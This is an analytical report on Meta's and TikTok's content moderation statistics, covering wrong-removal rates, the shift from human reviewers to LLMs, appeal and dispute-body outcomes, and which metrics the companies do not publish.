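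The share of removals that were wrong fell from at most 13% to about 8% on Instagram and hardly changed on Facebook. Meta published no worldwide precision figures for before January 2025, so its data can't show whether the new confidence requirement helped. A fall in the number of wrong removals wouldn't show that either, because that number also falls when a company removes less, as Meta did on Instagram in the EU.

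Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both. If these counts and the precision figures cover the same posts, Meta removed at least 365 million items on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram that quarter.

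Meta also stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is compatible with one wrong removal in ten, because the two figures have different denominators:

share of all content wrongly removed = share of content removed × share of removals that are wrong

Meta removed less than 1% of the content on the two platforms, which it put at "hundreds of billions" of items. The 52.7 million wrong removals were 11% of all removals and, if the total was 200 billion items, 0.03% of all content.

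The percentage of all items removed by mistake is of little use for judging the software, because it would be tiny even if the software were poor. Meta removed 490 million of 200 billion items, so it could have got 40% of its removals wrong and still truthfully reported a figure below 0.1%. A company deciding whether people should check its removals needs to know what percentage of those removals were mistakes.

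### A bug that a quarterly average hides

In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta reported that its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent, but did not say how long the bug lasted, how many posts it affected or whether Meta restored them.

At the third quarter's pace, a week with twice as many wrong removals would add about 4 million of them. That would lower the two platforms' combined precision for the quarter just from 89.2% to 88.5%, so a company that looked only at quarterly precision could easily miss the failure.

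The number of removals would be a poor warning too. When about a tenth of removals are wrong, doubling the wrong ones raises the total by only 11%, and the hourly alarm in the newspaper's plan would go off only if removals tripled. A random sample of removals would work much better. During the bug, the share of wrong removals would rise from 11% to 19%, so a sample of 600 would contain about 116 errors instead of 65. The company would have to draw the sample daily to catch a bug that lasted only a day or two.

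### How fast Meta replaced its reviewers

In December 2025 Meta was testing LLMs for moderation and expected to move to them "over the next few years". In March 2026 Meta added the condition that AI must first beat the existing systems in all its tests. People would still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, and decide when to inform the police. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators.

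In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on when Meta replaced the first half. *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, and *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, from the Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda, date it to 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives no year. The later date is much more likely, because Meta said in December 2025 that it was testing the models and in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them.

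The reported half is a share of requests for human review, not of all moderation decisions. Older software already made many decisions that never reached a reviewer, so the figure doesn't show what share of Meta's moderation is still done by people.

According to the Financial Times's sources, the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the new models moderate better.

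### The claim of 13% fewer errors

Meta says that in tests it has run since March 2026, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more of the real violations. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the tests were internal and nobody has verified them independently. It is also unclear how Meta ran them, what it counted as an error or which languages it included.

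Both percentages are relative to the reviewers' performance. For example, if reviewers got 4% of decisions wrong and found 80% of violations, the LLMs would get about 3.5% wrong and find 88%. Since the LLMs can't find more than 100% of violations, the reviewers found at most 91%, assuming both judged the same posts.

An average improvement of 13% may include tasks on which the LLMs do worse than people. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that test counts towards the average, the improvement on the other tasks must average less than 13%. Meta's condition that AI must do better than people in every test is stricter than an average, because it would rule out handing over the tasks on which AI does worse. But outsiders would need to see the test results to check whether Meta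 has kept to this condition.

Some of Meta's other early results cover only one kind of error. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed, but Meta didn't say how many harmless messages the system blocked. Another cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. That suggests fewer impersonators got through, but the drop could have come partly from removing genuine accounts or harmless fan pages.

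It is also unclear which model the 13% applies to. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model is weak evidence about another, so Meta would need to repeat the comparison after the switch. The models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat the reviewers' misunderstandings of a rule. If the people who provide the correct answers for the test share those misunderstandings, the test won't reveal them.

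The precision figures can't confirm or refute the claim. If 10% of Facebook's removals were wrong and that share fell by 13%, precision would rise from 90% to 91.3%. The published change, from "more than 90%" to "around 91%", is consistent with either that improvement or no improvement.

The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls the move to more advanced AI promising, partly because it spares reviewers some of the most disturbing material. The Board also wants Meta to publish its assessments and accept independent oversight of the change.

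### What Meta's employees report

Some Meta employees who spoke to the Financial Times in June objected to the speed of the change. One said that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them without telling the author, and that there was too little oversight. According to heise online, employees also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

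In November 2026 several employees described the results to the Guardian. According to Infobae, Meta had cut some moderation teams to half or a third of their former size, and one employee called them "skeleton teams". The employees said that the software often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users now found it much harder to reach a person who could reverse a mistake. Meta replied that users can appeal, and rejected as unfounded claims that it enforces its rules according to people's politics.

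Anonymous accounts like these can't establish an error rate, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the software harshly. But their complaints are consistent with a precision of 91%, which at Meta's volume still means tens of millions of wrong removals a quarter. The mistakes could also be concentrated in a few languages. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language and still be inaccurate in it. If the LLMs fail in one language, the smaller teams will make it harder to return posts in that language to human review.

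Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026 and 210 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate in 2026 was almost five times the 2025 rate. This fits the employees' accounts, but it is weak evidence because the count depends on how many people know of the group and contact it. Infobae notes that the incidents were not necessarily mistakes and that AI did not necessarily cause them. Some headlines give 657 incidents for 2026, but that total includes other companies' platforms.

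### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The total covers videos, live streams, advertisements and product listings. It also includes comments for the first time, so it isn't comparable with earlier totals. Software handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals, software made about 105 million of them and got about 2.5 million wrong.

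The trade publication calls this "high accuracy", but Trujillo and colleagues list the 97.6% as TikTok's precision and give its accuracy as 91.8%. It is unclear who carried out the later checks and how they chose which removals to check.

The same researchers list TikTok's recall as 93.8%, which is also the share of content that Global Dating Insights says software handled alone. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Accuracy normally includes the harmless posts that software correctly leaves up. In a set with no such posts, with *q* for precision and *r* for recall, it would be:

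accuracy = 1 / (1/*r* + 1/*q* − 1)

For TikTok this gives 91.7%, against the 91.8% it reported, so the figures probably describe only posts that TikTok removed. In that case, "recall" is the share of removed violations that software removed without human involvement, and violations that nobody found don't count as misses. A platform could reach 100% by having software make every removal, however much abuse it left online.

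The headline figures also don't show that TikTok's software is more precise than Meta's. The table lists Meta's own figures beside those that Trujillo and colleagues took from the EU reports.

| Platform and period | Decisions covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, third quarter of 2025 | Removals worldwide, by software or people | Over 90% |
| Instagram, third quarter of 2025 | Removals worldwide, by software or people | Over 87% |
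| Facebook, second half of 2025 | Automated moderation in the EU | 96% |
| Instagram, second half of 2025 | Automated moderation in the EU | 97% |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | Automated moderation in the EU | 97.6% |

TikTok and Instagram are almost level on the EU measure. Instagram's two figures differ by up to ten points, although they cover overlapping periods. This may be because the software is more precise in Europe, because people make more of the mistakes, or because Meta calculated the two figures differently. A company comparing vendors should insist on the same definition and the same set of texts for all of them.

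### What appeals and disputes add

Appeals provide evidence beyond the platforms' own samples. Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This can be consistent with a precision of around 90% because people don't appeal at random. Someone whose holiday photograph was removed has more reason to appeal than someone who posted an obvious scam.

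If a platform makes 1,000 removals and 100 are wrong, its precision is 90%. If 31 of the 100 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 72 of the other 900 do, the platform receives 103 appeals and should grant 31, or 30%. Granting 30% of appeals is therefore consistent with 90% precision if people whose posts broke no rule are about four times as likely to appeal as the others, which is quite plausible. With a different ratio, the same 30% would fit a much higher or lower precision.

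Appeals Centre Europe is one of the EU's independent dispute bodies. Its staff judge whether Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube followed their own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026.

| Disputed decision | Cases in which staff saw the content | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving up content reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
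| Leaving up any content | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removing content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspending an account | Under 150 | 35% |

For reported hate speech, the Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's. The platforms had a second chance to remove these posts when someone reported them, so the results suggest that companies can't rely on user reports to make up for their classifiers' misses.

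The 70% still doesn't measure the share of hate speech that platforms miss, because campaign groups sent many of the cases and chose posts they believed broke the rules. Three such groups accounted for over 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its disputes, which were mostly about posts in Slovak. Campaigners could collect examples from the hateful posts a platform left up and win most of their disputes, whether the platform had removed 95 of every 100 such posts or only ten.

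The platforms also influence which cases the Centre can judge. In another 7,378 cases, the Centre didn't receive the content and decided for the user by default. Including these default decisions would raise the overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%, but they don't show whether the platforms' original decisions were right. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about them, so there is little outside evidence about decisions that can cause people to lose their income.

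### Figures that neither company provides

Meta's worldwide reports don't give recall, the share of violations its systems catch, so they don't show whether those systems miss more or fewer violations after the move from reviewers to LLMs. The reports give prevalence, which Meta defines as the share of views that go to violating content. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to LLMs. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events.

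Both explanations may be right, but prevalence can't confirm them. Prevalence roughly doubles if people post twice as much violent material and recall, the share the software catches, stays the same, but it also doubles if people post the same amount and the software misses twice as much.

Measured prevalence can change even when the posts and the software stay the same. Meta attributed several increases in late 2025 largely to new training and procedures for its reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. In March 2026 it announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports, so the reported fall in nudity may partly reflect the new way of measuring it. A company that replaces its labellers or their instructions should label the same sample using both the old and the new method, so that it can separate the effect of the new method from a real change in prevalence.

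Meta reports recall for its automated moderation in the EU, but the figures for the second half of 2025 mostly predate the LLMs. Later figures calculated by the same method would be a better test of the change than anything in the worldwide reports.

A single precision figure for each platform also does not show how precision differs between rules, such as those on spam and on violence. The figures combine decisions by older software, LLMs and people, so they do not show how often each is wrong, which a company choosing between them needs to know. Meta says its precision figure covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions.

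Meta's own labellers decide which removals count as correct. Appeals Centre Europe judges independently, but users and campaigners chose its cases. An outside body could instead judge random samples of the posts Meta removed and the posts it left up, for each rule and language.
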